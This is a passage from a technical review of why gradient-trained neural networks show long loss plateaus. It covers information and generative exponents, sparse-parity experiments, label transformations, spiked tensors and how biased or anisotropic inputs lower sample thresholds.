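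The lower bounds in the same paper apply to idealised algorithms that receive noisy averages over the data, not to SGD itself. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a bound for ordinary SGD with Gaussian inputs. If the target is a product of p bounded functions, each depending on a different hidden direction, SGD needs at least about d^(p−1) steps to improve the loss noticeably. This holds even for deep networks, as long as the first layer is much narrower than d and rare extreme gradients do not dominate training. Their loss is minus the product of label and output, and the bound depends on k, so it applies only to the first plateau. For a target that begins with a leap of 1 and continues with a leap of 4, the bound is only of order d steps.

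A staircase-shaped loss curve can also arise without a search in high dimensions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, studied noise-free training from small initial weights. In their account, a network on a plateau computes something that a narrower network could compute, and each drop brings one or a few more units into use. They identify two causes:

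- **Differences in the data.** In a linear network, weights grow exponentially, and they grow faster along directions in which input and output are more strongly correlated. The network learns the strong directions first and waits for the weak ones.
- **Differences in the starting weights.** If a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, a unit that starts slightly ahead grows so much faster that the others are still tiny when it has finished.

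The two causes respond differently to interventions. Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in a simplified attention layer, which belongs to the quadratic type. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention layer but had little effect in linear networks. Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in both. Plateau length can therefore depend on width and initial scale as well as on d, so an experiment that varies d has to control for width and initial scale.

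Zhang and colleagues also predict that networks with large random initial weights generally do not show this behaviour, and that those with tanh neurons probably do not either. The theory is incomplete for deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses the escape from the first saddle, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof for all of training as an open problem.

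### Hidden units that have not yet specialised

Physicists described another kind of plateau in the 1990s. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed a "student" network that learns from labels produced by a fixed "teacher" network. Both have two layers, and only the student's first layer changes during training. With K hidden units in each network, the student matches the teacher only when each of its units imitates a different teacher unit.

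The network's hidden units all learn the same thing at first. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla studied a student with three hidden units (K = 3) whose initial overlaps with the teacher were at most 10⁻¹². All three units quickly moved to the average of the teacher's three directions, and the error stopped falling. This state is unstable, so tiny differences between the units grew until each specialised in one teacher unit, and the error then went to zero.

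On this plateau, each student unit has a correlation of 1/√K with every teacher unit, or about 0.58 for K = 3. In a search phase at d = 10,000, the correlation would be about 0.01. Measuring the correlations would therefore tell the two kinds of plateau apart, even where the loss curves look alike. The error on this plateau has also already fallen to 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student whose output is always zero.

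The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate and also depends on how different the units are at the start. In this theory, time is the number of samples divided by d. Small differences between the units grow exponentially, as m does when k = 2, so training from a random start should again take on the order of d log d samples, far fewer than the d^(k−1) needed for a hard search.

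The plateau arises because exchanging two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break this symmetry when the teacher network's units resemble one another. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to how strongly the parameters affect the output, has no such plateau at low learning rates. When each network trains on a fixed set of examples, the same symmetry produces a sudden transition as larger sets are used, according to *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*.

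### Sparse parities as a test on ordinary networks

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a wide range of networks on sparse parities. The input is a string of d random bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which k. This target has both leap k and information exponent k.

Knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the label. Someone who knows three of the four still guesses correctly only half the time, because the fourth bit flips the label at random. For d = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 possible sets of bits, and a computer that checked every set could usually rule out all but one with a few dozen examples. The difficulty is computational, because a gradient method does not check every set. The difficulty also depends on the bits being independent and unbiased. Parities can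 become easy to learn when the bits are biased, and *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) reports a similar effect for clustered inputs.

The main experiments combined d = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4. Barak and colleagues used fifteen network configurations, including:

- two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons;
- single neurons with a zigzag or sine-shaped response;
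- a "PolyNet", which multiplies k linear functions of the input.

The experiments also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the loss function and the distribution of initial weights. Each setting was run 25 times, with fresh samples at every step. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led at least 5 of the 25 trials to 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. Transformers and two-layer networks with just k neurons also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

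This positive result is broad, but its standard is lenient because a setting passed even if 80% of its runs failed at the best learning rate. On these small problems, the number of steps grew as d^O(k), a power of d whose exponent is at most proportional to k. In nearly all the networks, error stayed on a long plateau and then fell steeply. It fell from the start only in two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 polynomial neurons.

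### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that SGD searches at random among possible weights until it happens on the right ones. Such a search would also produce a long wait followed by sudden success.

Each attempt in a random search is independent of the ones before it, so the first success is more likely to come on the first attempt than on any other, and about 1% of runs would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. That would be about 10,000 runs in a million, but Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start of training.

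The waiting time also depended mainly on the initial weights, as the theory for a single direction predicts. Training runs that started from the same weights but used different random samples had similar loss curves, while runs that started from different weights had very different waiting times.

If neurons searched independently, a thousand of them should find the answer about a thousand times faster than one. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million neurons for k = 3 and d = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Beyond a moderate width, the typical waiting time stopped falling, and extra neurons mainly made very slow runs less common.

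They also looked inside the networks for a hidden progress measure, a quantity that helps predict, while the loss is still flat, when a run will succeed. They chose the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training. A weight that receives only random pushes moves like a random walk, so one that also receives a small steady push eventually moves farther. The measure rose during the plateau, and its rise clearly differed from what happened when networks trained on pure noise. The error began to fall only when the weights on the relevant bits had outgrown all the others.

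A progress measure like this is good evidence against memoryless search, but it does not identify the mechanism by itself. Barak and colleagues point out that an algorithm that tries every set of bits in a fixed order also has a progress measure, namely the number of sets it has tried. The stronger evidence for gradual learning is that the weights that grow are the ones the gradient should favour.

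### How the gradient singles out the relevant bits

Take one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1, and let the loss be minus the product of label and output. The neuron is active when more than half of the bits are +1. The population gradient for the weight on bit i is then, apart from its sign,

average of y · x_i · (1 if the neuron is active, 0 otherwise)

y is the product of the k relevant bits, and x_i² = 1. Multiplying y by x_i therefore cancels bit i if it is relevant, leaving a product of k − 1 bits, and otherwise gives a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient measures how strongly a majority vote among all d bits correlates with this product.

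The vote correlates more with the shorter product. For k = 2, the shorter product is a single bit, which agrees with the majority slightly more often than not. A product of three bits has a much weaker relation to it. In general, the correlation is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) for relevant bits and d^(−(k+1)/2) for irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. For d = 101, the exact formulas give these sizes:

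| k | Gradient on a relevant bit | Gradient on an irrelevant bit | 1 / gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | about 640 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | about 6.6 million |

An average over n samples has a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting the gap takes about 1/gap² samples, times a logarithmic factor for checking all d bits. This is d^(k−1) up to logarithms, the same threshold as for a single direction with k ≥ 3. This neuron fails for odd k because a symmetric majority vote has no correlation with a product of an even number of bits. Adding a bias term, which shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active, breaks the symmetry.

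Barak and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks with even k, initial weights of +1 or −1, and batches of about d^k samples. With a batch that large, a single step is enough to identify the relevant bits. Their experiments also succeeded with much smaller batches, even single samples, which the theorem does not cover. In numerical checks, other common initial weights often gave gaps of similar size, and the gap grew during training in a neuron with a sine activation.

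The small-batch analysis covers only a simplified PolyNet in which each linear function receives a separate group of bits. With this network, online SGD learns the parity in at most about d^(2k−1) steps, a much weaker guarantee than d^(k−1). For k ≥ 3 and large d, noise-free training of the same network provably spends nearly all its time with an error of at least 49%.

A wide network can detect the relevant bits from much less precise gradients than a single neuron needs. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that one neuron is enough if the error in its gradient is below order d^(−(k−1)/2), while a network of order d^(k−1) neurons can tolerate an error that does not shrink with d. That network contains a specially constructed group of neurons for every possible set of k − 1 bits. Barak and colleagues used more neurons than this in some runs, with ordinary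 random weights, and saw no comparable gain in speed, so the benefit of width depends on how the neurons are initialized.

### Where the power law bends

Barak and colleagues also measured waiting times for selected networks at every d from 10 to 40, with parities of up to eight bits and 1,000 runs per point. For small d, the times follow a power law. For larger d, the fitted exponent increases, so the waiting time grows faster than the small-d power law predicts. With a constant learning rate and standard training, the d^O(k) scaling does not hold indefinitely.

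They hypothesize that the weights drift during the long wait, which changes the gradient before SGD has collected enough evidence from it. In the theory for one direction, the largest useful step shrinks as d^(−k/2), so another possible reason is that any fixed learning rate eventually becomes too large as d grows. In either case, an exponent fitted between d = 10 and d = 30 is a poor guide to the wait at d = 1,000. These experiments are much stronger evidence for gradual, hidden learning than for a particular power of d.

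Later work has brought theory and practice closer together. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Merrill and colleagues traced the sudden drop to rapid weight growth in a small group of neurons, and Kou and colleagues proved a result for sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. According to the summary of the theory in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), sign-SGD needs only about log d steps if each batch contains about d^(k−1) samples. A plateau can therefore span many samples but few steps, so a test of the theory has to count samples.

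In Paren's own experiments, transformers that saw the same training set repeatedly had a fixed number of steps to learn parities of about half the input bits. More distinct examples sometimes slowed learning so much that final accuracy fell. In one comparison, a model with twice the width, twice the training steps and thirty times as many examples did worse than the smaller one. For two-layer networks, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing samples lowers the number needed from d^max(leap − 1, 1) to d^max(leap/2, 1).

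## Does the sample threshold belong to the task or to the algorithm?

If reusing samples lowers the exponent, as Abbe and colleagues conjecture, then d^(k−1) cannot measure only the difficulty of the target. Researchers have analysed several algorithms on the link function z³ − 3z, for which k = 3. Three of them need different numbers of samples even though the inputs, labels and hidden direction are the same. Leaving out constants and logarithms, online SGD needs d² samples, which is 100 million at d = 10,000. SGD on a smoothed version of the loss needs d^1.5, or one million. SGD that computes two gradients on each example needs only d, or 10,000, and no method can succeed with a smaller power of d.

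### Smoothing the loss

The search is slow because the loss is nearly flat around m = 0. Damian and colleagues replace the loss at w with its average over many points around w. Each point is w plus a step of length λ in a random direction perpendicular to w, rescaled to length 1. The random direction has its own small correlation c with the true direction v, of size about 1/√d and of either sign. For k = 3, leaving out the rescaling, m³ becomes

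average of (m + λc)³ = m³ + 3m · λ²/d

because the odd powers of c cancel and c² averages 1/d. The new term is proportional to m, so the smoothed loss slopes downwards even at m = 0. The slope of m³ is zero only at m = 0 itself and positive on both sides, so averaging over a neighbourhood gives a positive number. For k = 4, the same calculation produces a term in m², as in a problem with k = 2.

Smoothing also reduces the noise. The random errors in one example's gradient differ from point to point, so they partly cancel in the average, and they cancel more when the points are farther apart. At λ = d^(1/4), two of the points are about as unrelated as two random directions, and a larger λ does not reduce the noise further. For d = 10,000, this λ is 10. With k = 3, smoothing then raises the ratio of the squared signal to the squared noise at a random start from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸. All the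 points use the same example, so the averaging takes more computation but no extra samples.

In general, the search takes about d^(k−1) / λ^(2k−4) samples, which equals the original threshold when λ = 1 and d^(k/2) when λ = d^(1/4). Damian and colleagues tested the formula for k = 3, 4 and 5 with d between 256 and 8,192, and the fitted exponents were close to k/2. These experiments test the power law directly, unlike the simulations at d = 3,000.

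### What a gradient can extract from the labels

Smoothing cannot go below d^(k/2), because it uses the labels in the same limited way as ordinary SGD. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to (prediction − y) times the gradient of the prediction. The label y therefore appears only to the first power, multiplied by some function h of the input. Averaged over the data, everything such an algorithm learns about the labels has the form

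average of y · h(x)

Computer scientists call this average a correlational statistical query. A general statistical query is the average of any function of x and y, such as y² · h(x). In both cases, the theory assumes the algorithm receives each average with a small error, roughly that of an estimate from n samples.

The lower bound for correlational queries comes from comparing candidate directions. Two random directions have a correlation of about 1/√d, so the labels they would produce have a correlation of about (1/√d)^k = d^(−k/2). This overlap is so small that a single query can rule out very few candidates. An algorithm of this type therefore needs at least about d^(k/2) samples, unless it makes exponentially many queries. Smoothing matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

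General queries can do better because a function of the label may have a smaller information exponent than the label itself. For y = z³ − 3z, two averages are enough to see this. The even powers of a standard normal z, from z² to z¹⁰, average 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945, so

average of y² · (z² − 1) = 105 − 7·15 + 15·3 − 9 = 36

average of y³ · z = 945 − 9·105 + 27·15 − 27·3 = 324

| Label used | Average with z | Average with z² − 1 | Information exponent |
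|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| y² | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| y³ | 324 | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the labels turns the task into a k = 2 problem, and cubing them removes the plateau altogether.

The graph of z³ − 3z shows why. A label between −2 and 2 can come from a positive or a negative z, and these cancel on average. A label above 2 occurs only if z is above 2. About 2.3% of examples have such a label, and their inputs average to a vector of length 2.4 along v. Cubing the labels works similarly because it gives most of the weight to the largest ones. An algorithm designed for this target could apply such a transformation before training, but ordinary gradient descent would have to produce it by itself.

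### Two gradients from the same example

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, showed that a second gradient on the same example is enough. Suppose a neuron computes σ(w·x) and the loss is 1 − y · σ(w·x). The algorithm first takes a trial step of size ρ:

trial w = w + ρ · y · σ′(w·x) · x

It then computes the gradient again for the same example, at the trial weights. The neuron's input is now

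(trial w)·x = w·x + ρ · y · σ′(w·x) · ‖x‖²

The squared length ‖x‖² is about d, so even a tiny step of ρ = c/d shifts the neuron's input by c · y · σ′(w·x), which does not shrink as d grows. The second gradient contains y once as a factor and again inside σ′. Writing s for w·x and expanding σ′ gives the factor

y · σ′(s) + c · y² · σ″(s) σ′(s) + ½ c² · y³ · σ‴(s) σ′(s)² + …

that multiplies x. The powers y² and y³ are the ones that make z³ − 3z easy. A fresh second example would not produce them. Its inner product with the first is only about √d, so the shift would be of order 1/√d, and it would mix the labels of two unrelated examples.

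Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that this algorithm reaches a fixed positive m with on the order of d samples if some polynomial of the label has information exponent 1, and with at most about d (log d)² if the smallest such exponent is 2. Every polynomial link function belongs to one of these two groups. The result holds for almost every value of c but requires a suitable σ. A single neuron also needs a favourable start, which has probability one half, but using a few neurons makes success very likely. For z³ − 3z, the threshold is even lower than the d^1.5 that Abbe and colleagues conjectured for reused samples.

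Transforming the label can also make several hidden directions easier to find together. The product x₁x₂x₃ of three Gaussian coordinates has leap 3, but in simulations the algorithm found all three directions in about d log d steps, because the square of the product depends on x₁², x₂² and x₃² separately. If the label is only the sign of that product, its square is always 1, and every other function of it is also a constant plus a multiple of the label. Transforming the label therefore doesn't make sparse parities easier to learn, so the plateaus that Barak and colleagues observed are better evidence of a hard task than a plateau on z³ − 3z would be.

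A staircase can still help. When Arnaboldi and colleagues added the term x₁² − 1 to the sign of x₁x₂x₃, the algorithm found x₁ first and then used it to find the other two coordinates, again in about d log d steps.

### Why the learning rate matters

Reusing data does not guarantee a lower threshold. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, uses the whole dataset at every moment, yet the best known guarantees for it still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, attribute the difference to the learning rate. In the expansion above, the coefficient of y² is proportional to the size of the trial step, so with a very small step the term is too weak to matter.

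They demonstrate this with an algorithm that uses a different learning rate for each layer. The network has one neuron with input weights w and output weight a. For each example, the algorithm first updates the output weight and then uses the new value to update w:

new a = a + η · y · σ(w·x)

step for w ∝ y · (new a) · σ′(w·x) · x

Substituting the first line into the second gives the usual term in y and another in η · y². The output weight has just changed in proportion to the label y, so multiplying by it introduces a second factor of y.

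For z³ − 3z, the number of samples needed is the smaller of d² and d/η², up to logarithms. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the number stays at 100 million for any rate η of 0.01 or less. It falls to one million at a rate of 0.1 and to 10,000 at a rate of 1. In a simulation at d = 50, the number of samples stayed constant up to a critical η and then fell in proportion to 1/η², as the formula predicts. The threshold can therefore change by a factor of d even when the architecture, loss and data stay the same.

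Tsiolis and colleagues obtain higher powers of the label with more layers, up to y^D for D layers, although their analysis requires a sparsely connected network and further assumptions about σ.

### Which targets remain hard

The generative exponent, q, is the smallest information exponent obtainable by applying a function to the labels. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and gave an equivalent definition that involves no search over functions. Under that definition, q is the smallest j for which the average of the Hermite polynomial h_j(z) among examples with the same label depends on the label.

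The generative exponent q never exceeds the information exponent k and is often much smaller. Every polynomial link function has q = 1, or q = 2 if it is even. If the label is z times independent random noise of mean zero, its average is zero for every input, so k is infinite and the squared error contains no signal. Squaring the label gives a noisy version of z², and q = 2.

The 2024 paper gives three bounds on the number of samples:

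- With unlimited computation, order d samples are enough.
- Algorithms based on statistical queries need at least about d^(q/2), unless they make more than polynomially many queries. Under a standard conjecture about low-degree polynomials, this holds for all polynomial-time algorithms on problems with some noise.
- An efficient algorithm succeeds with about d^max(1, q/2).

The last two bounds match for q ≥ 2. So for q > 2, the data can contain more information than a fast algorithm can extract.

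The link function z² exp(−z²) has such a gap, with k and q both equal to 4. Each label below the maximum is compatible with two values of z², one below 1 and one above 1. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to 1 for every label, which is also the average of z² when the label is unknown. The averages of z and z³ − 3z are both 0 by symmetry. Transforming the labels can only reweight these averages, so it cannot create a signal of order 1, 2 or 3. Online SGD needs about d³ samples for this target, and the best efficient algorithm needs about d².

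*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) describes link functions with q > 2 as typically fine-tuned, since small changes to them often restore an exponent of 1 or 2. Parity-like targets are the notable exception. Smooth link functions with arbitrarily large q exist, but they are unlikely to come up often.

Noise can also increase the number of samples needed to learn the easier targets. Defilippis and colleagues study even link functions f when the label is mostly noise. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the smallest power for which f(z)^β correlates with z² − 1. λ now stands for the ratio of signal to noise in the label. The best approximate message passing algorithm needs about d/λ^β samples, whereas the information-theoretic limit is at most of order d/λ. For z², β = 1 and the two grow at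 the same rate. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β = 2, so halving λ quadruples the number of samples the algorithm needs but at most about doubles the information-theoretic limit. The power of d is 1 throughout, so a long wait at one particular d need not come from a high power of d.

### Can a neural network reach the lower limit?

The efficient algorithm in the 2024 paper is not a neural network, and computing a second gradient on each example still requires about d^(q−1) samples when q > 2. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* by proving that a gradient method can train a two-layer network with about d^max(1, q/2) samples for every q. In simulations with z² exp(−z²), the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

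The method combines smoothing, which averages gradients over many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron's weights, with a specially designed loss that transforms the labels. The activation function must contain no Hermite polynomials of order below q, because they would add noise that the averaging cannot remove, so the designer has to know q in advance. The result shows that the architecture is not the obstacle, but few people would train a network this way without already knowing a good deal about the target.

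Chen and colleagues also calculate that a larger batch alone does not reduce the number of samples needed, because it replaces many small steps with one accurate step that uses as many samples. Averaging over n fresh examples multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio by n, from about d^(−q) to n · d^(−q) in the best case for plain SGD, where k = q. This ratio must exceed 1/d for the step to align with v noticeably better than a random direction does, which again requires n of order d^(q−1).

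### Three thresholds for the spiked tensor

The spiked tensor model separates the same levels without any labels to transform. With n noisy copies of a tensor of order p, the thresholds are, up to logarithms:

| Method | Samples | Order 3, d = 1,000 | Order 4, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best known efficient algorithms | d^(p/2) | 32,000 | 1 million |
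| Online SGD and the power method | d^(p−1) | 1 million | 1 billion |

One of the efficient algorithms is very simple. For p = 3, it averages the copies into one tensor Y and adds up the entries whose last two indices are equal:

u_i = Σ_j Y_ijj

The signal part of this sum is v_i · Σ_j v_j² = v_i, because v has length 1. The noise in each u_i is a sum of d independent terms of size 1/√n, so the noise vector has length about d/√n. The correlation between u and v is therefore about √n/d. With d^1.5 samples, this is d^(−1/4), or 0.18 at d = 1,000, compared with 0.03 for a random start. The power method can recover v from this starting point. For p = 4, the same summation gives a matrix, and its leading eigenvector is the estimate. Both are spectral methods. Damian and colleagues note that smoothing with a very large λ amounts to the same procedure.

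Up to constants, the order-3 tensor and the link function z³ − 3z have the same population loss, −m³. Online SGD needs about d² samples for both. The best efficient algorithm needs about d samples for the link function but, as far as anyone knows, about d^1.5 for the tensor. So the shape of the loss around m = 0 determines how long online SGD searches, but not how many samples other algorithms need.

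Even the lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms have exceptions. Barzilai and Shamir point out that gradient methods can find v in an order-2 tensor (a matrix) with order d samples, although statistical-query arguments imply that d² are needed. Those arguments allow for the worst possible error in each average, whereas real sampling errors are random and partly cancel. For certain periodic link functions, special algebraic algorithms can also succeed with fewer samples than the bounds require, if the labels have no noise.

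### The case for the original threshold

Despite these shortcuts, the d^(k−1) threshold holds for a large class of networks under weaker assumptions than the original theorem's. That theorem kept w on a sphere, and its full lower bound required very small steps, with a learning rate of at most about d^(−3/2) for k = 3. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) let the weights change length freely and prove that a two-layer network still needs about d^max(k−1, 1) samples before its loss improves noticeably. Their result allows the width to be any power of d and the learning rate to be as large as about 1/√d.

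The proof tracks a neuron's weights during training. With one example per step, each update is a scalar multiple of the input x, which points in a nearly random direction. While the signal is weak, the sum of these updates behaves like a random walk with no preferred direction. The sum's component along v grows, but its total length grows about √d times as fast, so the correlation stays near 1/√d.

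The theorem also requires batches of one example and a bounded target, so it covers z² exp(−z²) but not z³ − 3z, which is unbounded. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps needed but not the number of samples. The theorem does not cover algorithms that reuse examples or transform labels, so its bound does not conflict with the faster algorithms that do so.

Barzilai and Shamir's result limits an earlier hope that SGD might smooth the loss by itself. In their work on smoothing, Damian and colleagues observed that the weights in SGD jitter around a slowly moving point, so that over time they follow an average gradient. They conjectured that this could let small-batch SGD reach the d^(k/2) sample threshold if the learning rate and batch size were well chosen. Under Barzilai and Shamir's conditions, where each step uses a single fresh example, SGD cannot reach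 that threshold for k ≥ 3. The conjecture could still hold for training that reuses data.

A small information exponent does not guarantee fast learning either. The target sin(√d · z) has k = 1 but oscillates rapidly. Barzilai and Shamir prove that SGD on two-layer networks makes almost no progress on it in exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if the neurons are sine functions.

### Which case does language-model pretraining resemble?

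No theorem covers this question, so the answer below is an inference from the mechanisms above. Developers usually pretrain language models on large batches of mostly fresh text, with some passages repeated. They commonly use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients.

This uses data in much the same way as online SGD. Chen and colleagues calculate that large batches alone should reduce the number of steps but not the number of samples. Even when an example is reused, it produces the extra powers of y only if its earlier use changed the weights enough. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides each one's contribution by B, so the change is small unless the learning rate is much larger to compensate. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect their mechanism to work across separate passes through a dataset, but they proved it only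 for two gradients in immediate succession.

Adam's division is nonlinear, and applied to a single example it would transform the label. In a large batch, however, it acts on a gradient that already mixes the labels of many examples. The result for sign-SGD, a simpler relative of Adam, is consistent with this, since sign-SGD learns sparse parities in few steps but still needs about d^(k−1) samples.

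The layer-by-layer algorithm of Tsiolis and colleagues also has no direct counterpart in standard training, which computes the gradients of all layers before changing any of them.

Pretraining also differs from the theory in using tokens rather than numbers as labels, which probably matters more. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains a separate term for each token in the vocabulary, which depends on whether that token came next. Any function of the token is a weighted sum of these yes-or-no indicators, so the gradient already has access to every transformation of the label. A neuron with random output weights even applies a random transformation from the start. If one trained a network to predict which of several bins the value of z³ − 3z falls into, the k = 3 plateau should in general disappear without any reuse of data.

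The generative exponent is therefore likely to be a better guide than the information exponent to how many samples a language model needs to learn a feature from its next-token targets. If most natural targets have q = 1 or 2, a search for a single direction should take no more than about d log d samples. Learning would need more samples if the target involved something like a parity, in which several features are useless until the model has found all of them, or a large leap between one learned feature and the next.

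## Do the thresholds survive realistic data and deeper networks?

A parity is hard to learn when every bit is +1 half the time, because its signals then cancel exactly. Similarly, the link function z³ − 3z is hard to learn when z averages zero, because its rising and falling stretches cancel exactly. Real inputs are rarely this balanced, and they vary more in some directions than in others. Practical networks also have many more layers than those in most of the proofs. Each of these differences changes the thresholds, usually by lowering them.

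### Shifting the average input

Suppose the inputs are still Gaussian with the same spread, but their average is a vector α instead of zero. The projection v·x is then z + μ, where z is a standard normal variable and μ = v·α. For z³ − 3z, multiplying out gives

f(z + μ) = (z³ − 3z) + 3μ · (z² − 1) + 3μ² · z + μ³

The term 3μ² · z is a linear signal. Its weight is 0 without a shift and 0.75 for μ = 0.5, so even a moderate shift lowers k from 3 to 1. For a learner that fits the shifted function and starts at m = 0.01, the loss is about 360 times as steep as without the shift, and the plateau disappears.

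Many link functions besides z³ − 3z behave this way. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, drew α at random from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. They proved that any link function whose slope is bounded and whose graph bends somewhere between −1 and 1 then very probably acquires a linear signal that does not shrink as d grows. About d (log d)² samples are then enough to find v, whatever the information exponent was before the shift. The slope of z³ − 3z is not bounded, but they note that a much weaker limit on growth would be enough.

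The result also applies to z² exp(−z²), which stays hard for centred inputs even if the algorithm transforms the labels. However, "as easy as a linear function" refers only to the power of d. With μ = 0.5, the correlation between z and the label is 0.23 for z³ − 3z but only 0.04 for z² exp(−z²). The number of samples needed to detect a correlation grows as one over its square, so z² exp(−z²) should still need roughly 35 times as many samples as z³ − 3z.

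The theorem also does not show that ordinary SGD can handle a learner that fits f(w·x), which has its own shift, w·α, that changes whenever w moves. Cornacchia and colleagues instead use a modified two-stage algorithm, which trains on shifted inputs until m reaches a fixed positive value, then switches to centred inputs for the descent. The learner therefore needs access to both kinds of input.

The shift is also large. Its component along v is of order 1, but its total length over all d directions is about √d, the length of a typical input. At d = 10,000, a random shift of total length 1 would give μ ≈ 0.01 and a linear weight of only 0.0003. The guaranteed probability of success is just under one half, because half of all random starts have m < 0. Several runs from new random starts should make success likely.

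If the link function is unknown, Cornacchia and colleagues train a two-layer network instead. Their guarantee then weakens to about d² log d samples to find the direction and about d³ to fit the function as well, but these powers of d still do not depend on k.

Many networks standardise their inputs or the signals between layers, but subtracting α from the inputs does not restore the plateau, because the labels still follow f(z + μ) and still contain the linear term.

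### Biased bits

The same idea works for binary inputs. Let the bias μ_i of a bit be its average, so that a bit with bias 0.5 is +1 in 75% of examples. To find the linear part of x₁x₂x₃, one writes each bit as its average plus a deviation and multiplies out. The deviation of x₁ then has the weight μ₂μ₃. In general, the linear signal on one bit of a parity is the product of the biases of all the others:

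| Share of +1 | Bias of each bit | Signal, 3-bit parity | Signal, 6-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

With a bias of 0.1, detecting the signal of the six-bit parity takes about 10 billion samples, about as many as the d⁵ needed for unbiased bits at d = 100. By this estimate, bias shortens the wait only if it is well above 1/√d. A small bias can therefore remove the power law for very large d but make no practical difference at the d of a given experiment.

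Cornacchia and colleagues drew each bit's bias at random between −η and η, with η at most 0.75. They proved that, for fixed η, about d² samples are enough for a two-layer network to learn any target that depends on a fixed number of bits, whatever its leap. The network is trained one layer at a time, with a single step for the first layer. The amount of training required still rises steeply with the number of relevant bits, as a power of 1/η, and the old thresholds return if η shrinks towards zero.

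Some targets remain hard. For any fixed set of biases, the product (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)(x₃ − μ₃) is as hard to learn as a parity of unbiased bits, because subtracting the averages restores the cancellation. But such a target has to match the averages of the inputs exactly, and Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that high-complexity cases are rare.

They also trained all the weights of a two-layer network with 512 neurons together, using ordinary small-batch SGD. The target was x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, which has leap 3. With unbiased bits at d = 50, the error dropped quickly as the network learned x₁, then stalled. As η rose through 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the stalls gradually disappeared, and training time grew more slowly with d from d = 50 to 175. The stalls therefore fade under ordinary training as well as under the theorem's simplified training.

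These results weaken the case for long searches in language models, because most features of text are probably not present in exactly half of all examples. For a parity-like ability to require a long search, its features would have to be nearly balanced, or so numerous that the product of their biases is tiny.

### Unequal variances

Unlike in isotropic data, a few directions in real data usually account for much of the variation, and they often help predict the label. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, studied the simplest case, in which one direction has a larger variance than all the others.

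They proved that gradient descent on the sphere can fail completely, even with unlimited data, when the dominant direction is exactly the hidden direction v, although one would expect this alignment to help. For a ReLU neuron and k = 3, this happens when the variance along v exceeds the variance in other directions by a factor of up to about √d, or 100 at d = 10,000. The squared error includes the average of the squared prediction, which grows as w turns towards the dominant direction. Near m = 0, this penalty outweighs the gain from a better correlation with the label, so m stays at about 1/√d however long training runs.

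Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation removes the penalty, and batch normalisation, which is common in neural networks, does something similar. The dominant direction then helps by raising the correlation between w·x and v·x at a random start, from 0.01 to about 0.1 when d = 10,000 and the variance ratio is 100. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study gradient flow on a fixed dataset, where the guarantee requires d^k samples if the variances are equal. If the algorithm also rescales each direction by its variance, the guarantee for k = 3 falls from d³ to d² samples in this example. As the variance ratio approaches d, the number of samples approaches order d for every k. Without the rescaling, it approaches d³, which is an improvement only for k above 3.

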